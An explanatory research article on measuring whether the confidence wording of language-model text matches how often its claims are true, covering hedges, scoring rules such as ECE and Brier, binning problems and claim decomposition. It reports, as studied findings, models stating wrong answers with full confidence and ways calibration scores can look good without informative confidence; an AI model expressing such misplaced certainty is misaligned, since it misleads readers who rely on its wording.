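# Measuring the calibration of probability statements in free text

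## What does calibration mean for statements in a text?

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A biography, a medical note or a long chatbot answer contains many statements, and the wording of each conveys how sure the writer is, occasionally with a percentage, sometimes with a word such as "probably", but mostly by plain assertion. Measuring the calibration of such a text means checking whether the statements that sound 70% sure are true about 70% of the time, and whether those that sound certain are almost always true. Most recent research studies text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

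The unit of measurement is the *claim*, a statement from the text that a checker can judge true or false without the surrounding text. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives "X was born in Y" as an example. A sentence can contain several claims or, if it is a greeting, none.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens or grades a claim. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, includes verbs like "believe", modal verbs like "might" and adverbs like "probably". The same vocabulary includes phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I am sure that". People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with probability. For example, someone may say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" to be polite.

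*Stated confidence* is the probability that the wording conveys for a claim, through a number or a hedge. Different readers take the same phrase to mean different probabilities, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats stated confidence as a spread of values.

Researchers estimate *internal confidence* from the model itself rather than from its wording, in one of two main ways. The first uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can combine them into a score for a phrase. However, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out that token probabilities apply to a particular wording of a claim rather than to the claim itself. If a fact has twenty natural phrasings, each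 may have a low probability even if the model would state the fact every time. The second way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and compare its answers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked a question several more times, had a second model judge whether each new answer contradicted a given sentence, and used the share of answers without a contradiction as the confidence in that sentence.

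Calibration differs from *discrimination*, which is how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows the difference with a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. Conversely, a writer who puts 90% on every true claim and 80% on every false one separates them perfectly but is badly overconfident about the false ones. Even when a model is well calibrated, its errors can be hard to filter out. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model got 25% of its answers wrong, and reducing that to 5% by dropping the less confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

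Calibration is also a property of a set of claims. A single false claim that was given a 70% probability doesn't show poor calibration, because three in ten such claims should be false.

### From a quiz answer to a paragraph

The simplest case has one question, one answer and one probability. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, for the remainder when 23 is divided by 4. It answered "3" and gave its confidence as "Medium". A program can check the answer, and the experimenters had fixed in advance what probability "Medium" stands for, so a few thousand such questions are enough to compare confidence directly with accuracy.

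A paragraph has no fixed number of claims and no answer key, and most of its probabilities are implicit. One score for the whole passage is not enough. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a request to summarize the events of the Second World War. The response has to include many facts, and confidence in one of them is a poor guide to confidence in the next. Liu and Wang describe a biography in which the model flags a single unverified date with a confidence of 0.3, while the rest of the text may be sound.

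Even in short answers, probabilities are often implicit. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main referent removed. They did not ask the models to state their confidence, but recorded any hedges in the answers. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedging was a weak sign of error, as hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

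An evaluator has to decide how much confidence an unhedged sentence states. Sadi and colleagues coded a plain declarative sentence at the same middle level as one containing "likely", but readers seem to take it more strongly than that. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers that begin with a phrase like "It's definitely". Since most claims in ordinary prose are unhedged, the evaluator's choice strongly affects the result.

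An invented example shows the whole procedure. Suppose that a language model has produced the following passage about a person who does not exist:

> Ada Brandt was born in 1921 in Ghent. She probably studied chemistry, and I am 70% sure that she worked in Leiden or Delft.

The evaluator first splits the passage into four claims: that Brandt was born in 1921, that she was born in Ghent, that she studied chemistry, and that she worked in Leiden or Delft. A careless split would divide the last claim and assign 70% to Leiden and another 70% to Delft, which the passage does not assert. The evaluator then gives each claim a probability. The passage states 70% for the work claim, but the evaluator might assign 0.75 to "probably" and 0.95 to the two birth claims, which have no hedge, and these numbers may differ from what a reader would understand. Next, a *verifier*, usually another language model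 with retrieved documents, judges the claims. Suppose the records give 1921, Bruges, chemistry and Delft, so that only Ghent is false. The verifier may still make a mistake, for instance by finding a different Ada Brandt, born in 1934, and marking the correct birth year as false. Finally, the evaluator computes a score by comparing the probabilities with the verdicts. One of the two near-certain claims was false and both hedged claims were true, which suggests that the writer's confidence is misplaced, but four claims are too few to tell, and a well-calibrated writer with a little bad luck would produce the same result.

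*MetaFaith (2025)* has a similar example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which splits into one firm assertion and one tentative one. The full procedure goes back to Liu, Khalifa and Wang. They used one language model to extract the claims from a paragraph and locate the stretch of text behind each, then computed a confidence from the token probabilities of that stretch. A stronger model then judged whether passages from Wikipedia supported the claim. This confidence is internal to the model, so in the Ada Brandt example their evaluator would not treat "70% sure" as a probability.

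### Stated confidence, internal confidence and truth

That difference is easy to miss because papers use the word "calibration" for several comparisons. Suppose an evaluator asks the model ten more times where Ada Brandt was born, and it answers Ghent six times and Bruges four times. The claim that she was born in Ghent then has a stated confidence of about 0.95, an internal confidence of 0.6, and a truth value of false. Researchers can compare any two of these.

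- **Stated confidence against truth.** Are claims true as often as their wording suggests?
- **Internal confidence against truth.** Does the model's own spread of answers give warning of its errors, whether or not any warning reaches the page?
- **Stated against internal confidence.** Does the wording become more tentative where the model's answers vary? Truth does not enter into it, so this test needs no fact-checking.

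Yona and colleagues call agreement of the last kind "faithful uncertainty" and contrast it with the aim of matching the external world. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that most existing work on calibration takes the "factual" view, which compares confidence with correctness. These terms are not yet used consistently. Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a measure of how much the truth about a statement would surprise its readers, which belongs with comparisons of stated confidence and truth. The clearest usage available is in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reserves "calibration" for comparisons with correctness.

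None of the three results alone implies another. A model that firmly states the same wrong answer every time matches its words to its internal confidence but misleads its readers. Lin and colleagues noted the opposite possibility, that a model could produce calibrated statements by imitating a calibrated person, without having a matching internal state.

Zhang and colleagues asked 30 models for answers and a confidence from 0 to 10 for each. On classification tasks, where the probability of the chosen option gives an internal confidence, the average correlation between stated and internal confidence across individual questions was only 0.135. The correlation was slightly higher for models with extra training to follow instructions than for models without it (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be chance). But the stated confidence of the models with extra training was further from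 their actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.287 against 0.191. Judging models only by the agreement between stated and internal confidence could therefore have favored the worse-calibrated group. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models (2024)* reports a similar mismatch in explanations, whose language was far too assertive when internal certainty was low.

A report that a model is "calibrated" means little unless the reader knows which source of confidence the researchers measured, because different sources give different results even when compared with the same truth. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) scored the wording of answers, numerical confidence given on request, and the agreement among repeated answers. For the small model GPT-5-mini on a hard set of factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy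 was 48 percentage points for the wording, 29 for the requested numbers and 26 for the repeated answers. On another question set, the wording had a slightly smaller gap than the numbers, 29 points against 33, but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.57 against 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For a reader who acts on a text, the most important comparison is between stated confidence and truth. A historian who books a trip to the Ghent archives after reading that Ada Brandt was born in Ghent has only that sentence to rely on. She cannot see the token probabilities, and she will not ask the question ten more times. Rathi and colleagues tested how people respond to wording alone. Bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They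 relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. In a separate test on exam questions, where the researchers prompted models to express their certainty, strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o and 49% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

Yona and colleagues argue that matching a model's words to its internal confidence should take priority. They say a model may be unable to tell which of its confident answers are false, but its own uncertainty is in principle available to it, so honest hedging is an achievable goal. They add that readers could use such a hedge, because "I am uncertain" would mean that the model might well answer differently next time. This is a good argument about what to build, but it is less help to the historian, who needs to know how likely the archive is to hold the birth record. For the historian, an error the model repeats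 every time does as much harm as one it makes only sometimes. Yona and colleagues accept that confident errors would remain, and leave them to be addressed by improving what models know.

### Where the measurements came from

Ulmer and colleagues credit two papers published in 2022 with spurring interest in the topic. The older one, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in December 2020 and appeared in a journal in 2022. Mielke and colleagues tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for casual conversation, on trivia questions. Annotators graded each reply for correctness and for whether it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or answered confidently. The chatbot answered 29% of the questions confidently, and only 14% of those answers were correct. Mielke and colleagues then trained a second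 model to predict whether an answer would be right, and used the prediction to control how confidently the chatbot phrased it. BlenderBot was weak at facts even for its time, with under 5% of all answers correct, so these figures are of little use for judging later systems. Researchers still compare wording with correctness, and still use the name "linguistic calibration".

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalized probability". They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers, using its actual success rate on each type of problem as the target. When they tested it on types of problem it had not been trained on, it remained moderately calibrated. Both papers considered only one question and one answer at a time.

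In 2023, Liu, Khalifa and Wang extended calibration tests to longer text, testing seven models on outputs that ranged from short phrases to whole paragraphs. Within a model family, larger models were better calibrated on phrases but not necessarily on paragraphs, which is some evidence that quiz results do not simply carry over to longer text. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues tested the forecasts that a reader makes after reading the text instead of the claims in it.

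Research still focuses mainly on short answers and explicit numbers. Of the 53 papers since 2022 that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% had models express confidence as a number, and only 19% considered hedges that occur naturally in the prose. Liu and Wang wrote in April 2026 that methods for training models to report confidence were designed mainly for a single score per response.

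## How is calibration scored?

Once each claim has a probability and a correct verdict, researchers mostly compare the two with four scores: expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score, log loss and AUROC. An example with ten invented claims shows why the same text can do well on one score and badly on another.

| Probability given | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
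| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

Six of the ten claims are true. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of claims, $p_i$ is the probability given to claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that claim is true and 0 if it is false.

### ECE and the reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* has the probability on its horizontal axis and the share of true claims on its vertical axis. The ten claims give three points: (0.9, 0.75), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. The points for 0.9 and 0.7 lie below it, so the writer was overconfident about those claims. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the diagram to tables that meteorologists used around 1920 to check rain forecasts.

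ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, counting each point in proportion to its number of claims. When the probabilities take many different values, the evaluator first sorts the claims into bins, which are ranges such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the averages within each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $a_b$ is the share of them that are true, and $c_b$ is their average probability. With one bin for each of the three probabilities, the example gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14, so the writer's probabilities are off by 14 percentage points on average.

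### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A true claim given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a false one adds 0.81. At 0.7 the figures are 0.09 and 0.49, and at 0.5 every claim adds 0.25. The total for the ten claims is 2.5, so the Brier score is 0.25. Lower scores are better, but 0.25 is poor because anyone can get it by giving every claim 0.5.

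The Brier score is *proper*, which means honest probabilities give the best expected score. If a claim has a chance $q$ of being true and the writer gives it $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, a writer who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 0.9 can expect 0.25. Because the score compares each probability with the truth of that claim, it measures discrimination as well as calibration, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) points out.

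*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates these components. Let $k$ run over the groups of claims that share a probability $p_k$, let $a_k$ be the share of true claims in group $k$, and let $a$ be the share of true claims overall. Then:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

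*Reliability* is a calibration error like ECE, but with squared distances. Despite the name, lower is better. *Resolution* measures how much the groups differ in how often their claims are true, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall share of true claims and is largest when half are true.

For the ten claims, reliability is 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.04 + 0 = 0.025. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.015. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.25, as before. The sum is only an approximation when a bin contains claims with different probabilities.

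The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between texts. If 95% of the claims in a text are true, uncertainty is only 0.05, so even a writer with no idea which claims are false can get a low score. Forecasters often correct for this by dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty and subtracting the result from 1, which gives the improvement over always stating the overall share of true claims as the probability. For the ten claims this is −0.04, slightly worse than always stating that share.

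Unlike someone taking a quiz, the writer of a free text chooses which claims to make, and can improve the scores by adding easy ones. If the writer in the example added ten obvious truths and stated them with certainty, ECE would fall from 0.14 to 0.07 and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the difficult claims and their stated probabilities stayed the same.

### Log loss

Log loss is also proper, but a confident error costs much more:

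$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The penalty for a true claim is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01. The average penalty for the ten claims is 0.71. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of a true claim approaches 0 or that of a false claim approaches 1, and it is infinite when the probability reaches that limit. One infinite penalty makes the score of the whole text infinite, however good the other probabilities are.

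Language models can easily get an infinite log loss. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those, so its log loss is infinite. Tables that convert words to probabilities can have the same effect. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, convert "very low" confidence to 0 and "very high" to 1, so a single true claim marked "very low" would make log loss infinite.

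Evaluators can avoid infinite scores by capping the probabilities, for example at 0.01 and 0.99, but the cap then largely determines the result. If the writer had stated all ten claims with certainty, log loss would be about 1.8 with a cap of 0.99 and 2.8 with a cap of 0.999. The Brier score needs no cap, because each claim adds at most 1 to the sum.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The evaluator pairs every true claim with every false one and counts the share of pairs in which the true claim has the higher probability. Ties count half:

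$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the true claim higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. The three true claims at 0.9 each tie with the false claim at 0.9 and beat the other three false claims, so each gets 3.5 points. The two true claims at 0.7 get 2 points each, and the one at 0.5 gets half a point. The total is 15 out of 24, or 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

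AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the writer had said 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, AUROC would still be 0.625, although the text would be far more overconfident. AUROC is also undefined when every claim is true, which can easily happen in a short text. Pooling claims from many texts avoids that, but the result then partly depends on which texts had the easier subjects.

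### Why can an uninformative forecast win?

Now suppose the writer, like the model in Yona and colleagues' example, gives all ten claims a probability equal to the overall share of true claims, 0.6. The table compares these probabilities with the original ones and with two other sets.

| Probabilities given to the ten claims | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, as above | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.625 |
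| 0.6 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 for every claim | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.75 instead of 0.9, and 0.5 for the rest | 0 | 0.225 | 0.64 | 0.625 |

The constant 0.6 scores better than the original probabilities on ECE, the Brier score and log loss. Its ECE is 0 because there is only one group, and the group's probability matches its share of true claims. ECE does not measure whether groups differ from each other. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that replacing a classifier's confidences with its average accuracy also brings ECE to 0, but discards all the useful information. Meteorologists have long known that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative (*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, 2008).

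The Brier score includes resolution, but the constant still scores better. Its reliability and resolution are both 0, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.24. The original probabilities have a resolution of 0.015, which lowers their score, but the writer's overconfidence adds 0.025, for a total of 0.25. The proper scores are working correctly here. The writer has some knowledge of which claims are doubtful but states it so badly that a reader who takes the numbers literally would do better with the constant.

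The last row shows how much the knowledge could improve the score. Replacing each probability with the share of true claims in its group lowers the Brier score to 0.225, below the constant's 0.24. However, this *recalibration* is scored on the same ten claims whose verdicts it used. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that such a calculation overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. A fair test would derive the corrections from one set of claims and apply them to another.

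Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found this conflict between scores in real data. They tested small open-weight models on factual and mathematical questions. For 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly, they compared the confidence a model expressed through a fixed set of labels with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The labels had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but the sampled answers had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

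Always stating 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202. The sampled answers improved on that by about 28% and the labels by about 15%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the labels' low ECE to how close they stayed to the average accuracy. After recalibration, the probability from the labels never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have chosen the labels, the less informative signal. These were answers to separate questions, but the same arithmetic applies to claims from longer texts.

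Abbasli and colleagues, who did split answers into claims, report a more extreme case. On trivia questions, they adjusted the confidence of the model Llama-3.1-8B by *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to accuracy on separate data. This gave an ECE of 0.013, the lowest of the eight methods they tried with that model. But the adjusted confidence had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance, and a Brier score of 0.249, about what a constant 0.5 would get. It did not separate true answers from false ones, so it can't have given people a more usable signal for accepting or rejecting claims, although Abbasli and colleagues argue that such reductions in ECE do.

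### What happens when a text has no hedges?

An evaluator may decide to treat every unhedged sentence as stated with certainty. If the whole text is unhedged, every claim has a probability of 1 and there is only one bin. Its average probability is 1 and its share of true claims is the accuracy of the text, so:

$$\text{ECE} = \lvert \text{accuracy} - 1 \rvert = \text{error rate}$$

When the ten claims are stated without hedges, their ECE and Brier score are both 0.40, the same as the error rate. The Brier score equals the error rate because each false claim adds 1 to the total being averaged and each true claim adds 0. AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied.

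Ranking unhedged texts by ECE is therefore the same as ranking them by accuracy. A text with 5% errors has an ECE of 0.05 and looks well calibrated, though it gives no indication of which claims are wrong. A text by the same writer in the same tone, but on a more obscure subject, might have 40% errors and look badly calibrated.

It also means that almost any hedging looks like progress. Suppose the writer adds "I am 90% sure" to all ten claims. ECE drops from 0.40 to 0.30 and the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.33. With "I am 60% sure" throughout, ECE drops to 0. AUROC stays at 0.5 in both cases. So if ECE falls after a model's instructions change, this may only show that the model now hedges every claim equally. It is better to compare the new text with a baseline that gives every claim the same probability, equal to the text's accuracy. Hedges that help distinguish true claims from false ones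 should also raise AUROC or resolution.

Identical ECE and Brier scores with an AUROC of 0.5 are a sign that a method gives full confidence to every item. Abbasli and colleagues report this pattern for two methods tested with Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions. Both had an ECE and Brier score of 0.242 and an AUROC of 0.500, the same scores they would get by giving every item a confidence of 1 if 24.2% of the items were false.

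### Bins and small samples

In general, the evaluator must choose the bins, and the choice changes ECE even when the text, probabilities and verdicts stay the same. The ten-claim example avoids this problem because it has only three probabilities. Dai and Wang computed ECE for GPT-5.2's answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test. Using bins of equal width, they got 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Using ten bins that each held the same number of answers, they got 0.051. A difference of that size between two models could easily be mistaken for a real difference in calibration.

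Bins that are too wide hide errors. For example, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 might contain 50 claims at 0.62, of which 39 are true, and 50 claims at 0.78, of which 31 are true. The average probability and the share of true claims are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the writer's probabilities were 16 points too low for the first group and 16 points too high for the second.

Bins with too few claims have the opposite effect, because chance alone moves the share of true claims away from the probability, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. A perfectly calibrated writer who gives 0.7 to ten claims will have an average ECE of 0.11, compared with about 0.04 for 100 claims and about 0.01 for 1,000. If each claim has its own bin, ECE is the average distance between a claim's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The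 ten claims would then score 0.42 instead of 0.14.

Even an ECE of 0.14 is no evidence that the writer is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated writer who assigned a probability of 0.9 to four claims, 0.7 to four and 0.5 to two would have an ECE of 0.18 on average across the possible verdicts.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating data with a known true calibration error and confidences like those of image classifiers. With samples of 200 items in 15 equal-width bins, ECE was systematically large even for a perfectly calibrated model. The bias was worst for such models, so ECE is least trustworthy when a writer is well calibrated. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and bins with equal numbers of items were less biased than bins of equal width.

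The effect is smaller for a badly calibrated model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew subsets from 771 test sentences about pronouns. One model's average ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500. Random variation between subsets mattered more, with a standard deviation of 0.038 for 50 sentences and 0.008 for 500. The 0.008 understates the variation between samples of 500, since any two subsets of that size drawn from 771 sentences share many of them. A typical biography or chatbot answer has perhaps a few dozen claims, so an ECE for a single text is mostly noise.

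Researchers have proposed several rules for the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of items, and mentions a rule that makes the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of items. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of the sample size and rounds up, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 items. The conventional ten bins are reasonable for a sample of that size, but with only 30 claims they hold an average of three each.

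Roelofs and colleagues also recommend two corrected versions of ECE. One estimates how much of the gap in each bin is due to chance and subtracts it. The other, the "sweep" version, starts with two bins of equal size and adds more as long as the share of true items rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, so a reversal suggests that the bins have become too small. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep version for all its measurements of language models.

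The choice of measure can affect practical decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used several versions of ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The standard version led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three of the ten classifiers, and the sweep version did so for seven.

### What does smooth ECE change?

Bin edges cause sudden jumps. Suppose that a writer gives 0.5 to 100 claims and half of them are true, so that ECE is 0. Now raise the probability of the true claims to 0.501 and lower that of the false ones to 0.499. If there is a bin edge at 0.5, the true claims fall into one bin and the false ones into another, and ECE jumps to 0.499. No reader would notice the difference between the two texts. (AUROC jumps too, from 0.5 to 1, because it depends only on the order.)

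Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a weighted average. At each point $t$ on the scale from 0 to 1, they average the differences between truth and probability over all the claims, giving more weight to claims whose probability is close to $t$. The weights come from a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$. They then add up the absolute values along the scale:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl\lvert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\Bigr\rvert\,dt$$

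Overconfident and underconfident claims cancel out only to the extent that their probabilities are close. Błasiok and Nakkiran fold any part of a bell curve that falls below 0 or above 1 back into the scale, so that claims near the ends keep their full weight.

Błasiok and Nakkiran use the width $\sigma$ at which the result equals the width itself, so $\sigma$ is not an arbitrary choice like the number of bins. Exactly one such width exists because a wider curve never increases the result. They define this value as *smooth ECE*, and a program can find it quickly by trial and error.

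They also prove that smooth ECE always lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$, the *distance to calibration*, is the smallest average change in the probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, moving every probability by 0.001 restores perfect calibration, so $d$ is at most 0.001 and smooth ECE is below 0.07, while binned ECE was 0.499.

The difference between ECE and smooth ECE is often modest for less contrived data. In one of their illustrations, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and smooth ECE is 0.138. For the ten claims, both are 0.14 because none of the three groups is underconfident, so there are no opposing errors to cancel.

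Smooth ECE does not solve the constant-forecast problem, since giving 0.6 to all ten claims still scores 0. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes the smoothed reliability diagram for not showing how informative the forecasts are, an omission that made two recalibration methods hard to tell apart. Smoothing also does not remove the effect of chance in a small sample.

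Smooth ECE may also be unnecessary for stated confidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran say it is reasonable to give each probability its own bin when a forecaster uses only a few, such as multiples of 10%. The models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. A table that converts hedges to probabilities produces even fewer values. Smooth ECE is more useful for internal confidence, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

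Smooth ECE results from different papers are not always comparable, because the papers calculate it differently. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes the bell curve's width at 0.05, to bring its results closer to those from bins of that size. Abbasli and colleagues give a formula that does not fold the curve back at the ends of the scale. This probably explains why the two methods with an ECE of 0.242 have a smooth ECE of only 0.12. If every confidence is 1, half of each curve lies beyond the end of the scale, so the formula leaves out half of the error. Błasiok and Nakkiran's definition, which folds the curve back, would give 0.242.

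### Which scores do researchers report together?

Papers in 2026 commonly report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, use all three because a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish its successes from its failures. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use the same three, and include AUROC because a model that always gives the same probability can still be well calibrated. In their experiments, training with a reward for calibration lowered a model's ECE but did not raise its AUROC. Abbasli and colleagues add smooth ECE to the three. None of these papers lists log loss among its metrics.

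*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) gives another reason for combining calibration and discrimination scores. Right and wrong answers are often very unequal in number. If 95% of claims are true, assigning 95% confidence to every claim gives a low ECE and Brier score, and only a measure of discrimination shows that the confidence doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

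Murphy's three terms are less common in this literature, although they show directly why ECE and the Brier score disagree. Ghosh and colleagues report them together with ECE for 10 and 15 bins. For claims from free text, the number of claims and the share that are true are just as important. A reader can use the share to work out what a constant forecast would have scored, and the number to judge whether an ECE of 0.14 could be due to chance.

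## How is a text split into checkable claims?

The scoring example started with a list of ten claims. For a real text, the evaluator has to make that list, usually with a language model. Researchers call this step *claim decomposition*. It determines how many claims there are, how difficult they are and which hedge belongs to which claim, so two evaluators who split the same text differently can get different calibration scores even if they agree on the facts.

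### From sentences to claims

Most methods work through a text one sentence at a time. Suppose the passage about Ada Brandt continues:

> Her early career was remarkable. In 1946 she joined the company's dye laboratory, which she probably led from 1950.

The evaluator first selects the checkable content. "Remarkable" is an opinion, so the first sentence produces no claim. Selection can also shorten a sentence. Claimify, a method described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), uses a language model for selection. Given a sentence about a neutron star that spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it drops "mind blowing" and keeps the number.

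The next step is to resolve ambiguity. "The company" is clear if the text has mentioned only one company. Grammar can also be ambiguous. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced solar power and farming at companies A and B could mean that each company did both, or that each did one. Claimify uses a language model to assess whether readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would agree on one reading. If not, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

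The evaluator then splits the example sentence into two claims, that Brandt joined the laboratory in 1946 and that she led it from 1950. Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson divide "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim for each state, and point out that one could go further and extract the claim "California exists".

*Decontextualization* means rewriting a claim so that a checker can understand it without the surrounding text, for example by replacing "she" with "Ada Brandt" and "the company" with its name. Claimify puts details inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because they are less reliable than stated ones.

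The last step is to remove duplicates. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) converts each claim to a vector that represents its meaning. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, the program deletes the less complete claim. This can remove a stated confidence that is needed to measure calibration, for example when a biography states a birth year flatly in its first paragraph and with "probably" in its last.

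### From FActScore to TriQua

Much of this work builds on FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. FActScore gives a language model a few worked examples and prompts it to break each sentence of a passage into "independent facts". The score is the percentage of these claims that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports. But very short claims often leave out details that a fact-checker needs.

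VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), uses a single prompt to select, split and decontextualize claims. The prompt includes the sentence being processed, the three sentences before it and the one after it. VeriScore keeps qualifying details inside the claim. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, illustrate this with a sentence that gives the population of France in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore turns the sentence into one claim, which is safer to check, but a wrong year makes the whole claim false even if the rest is right.

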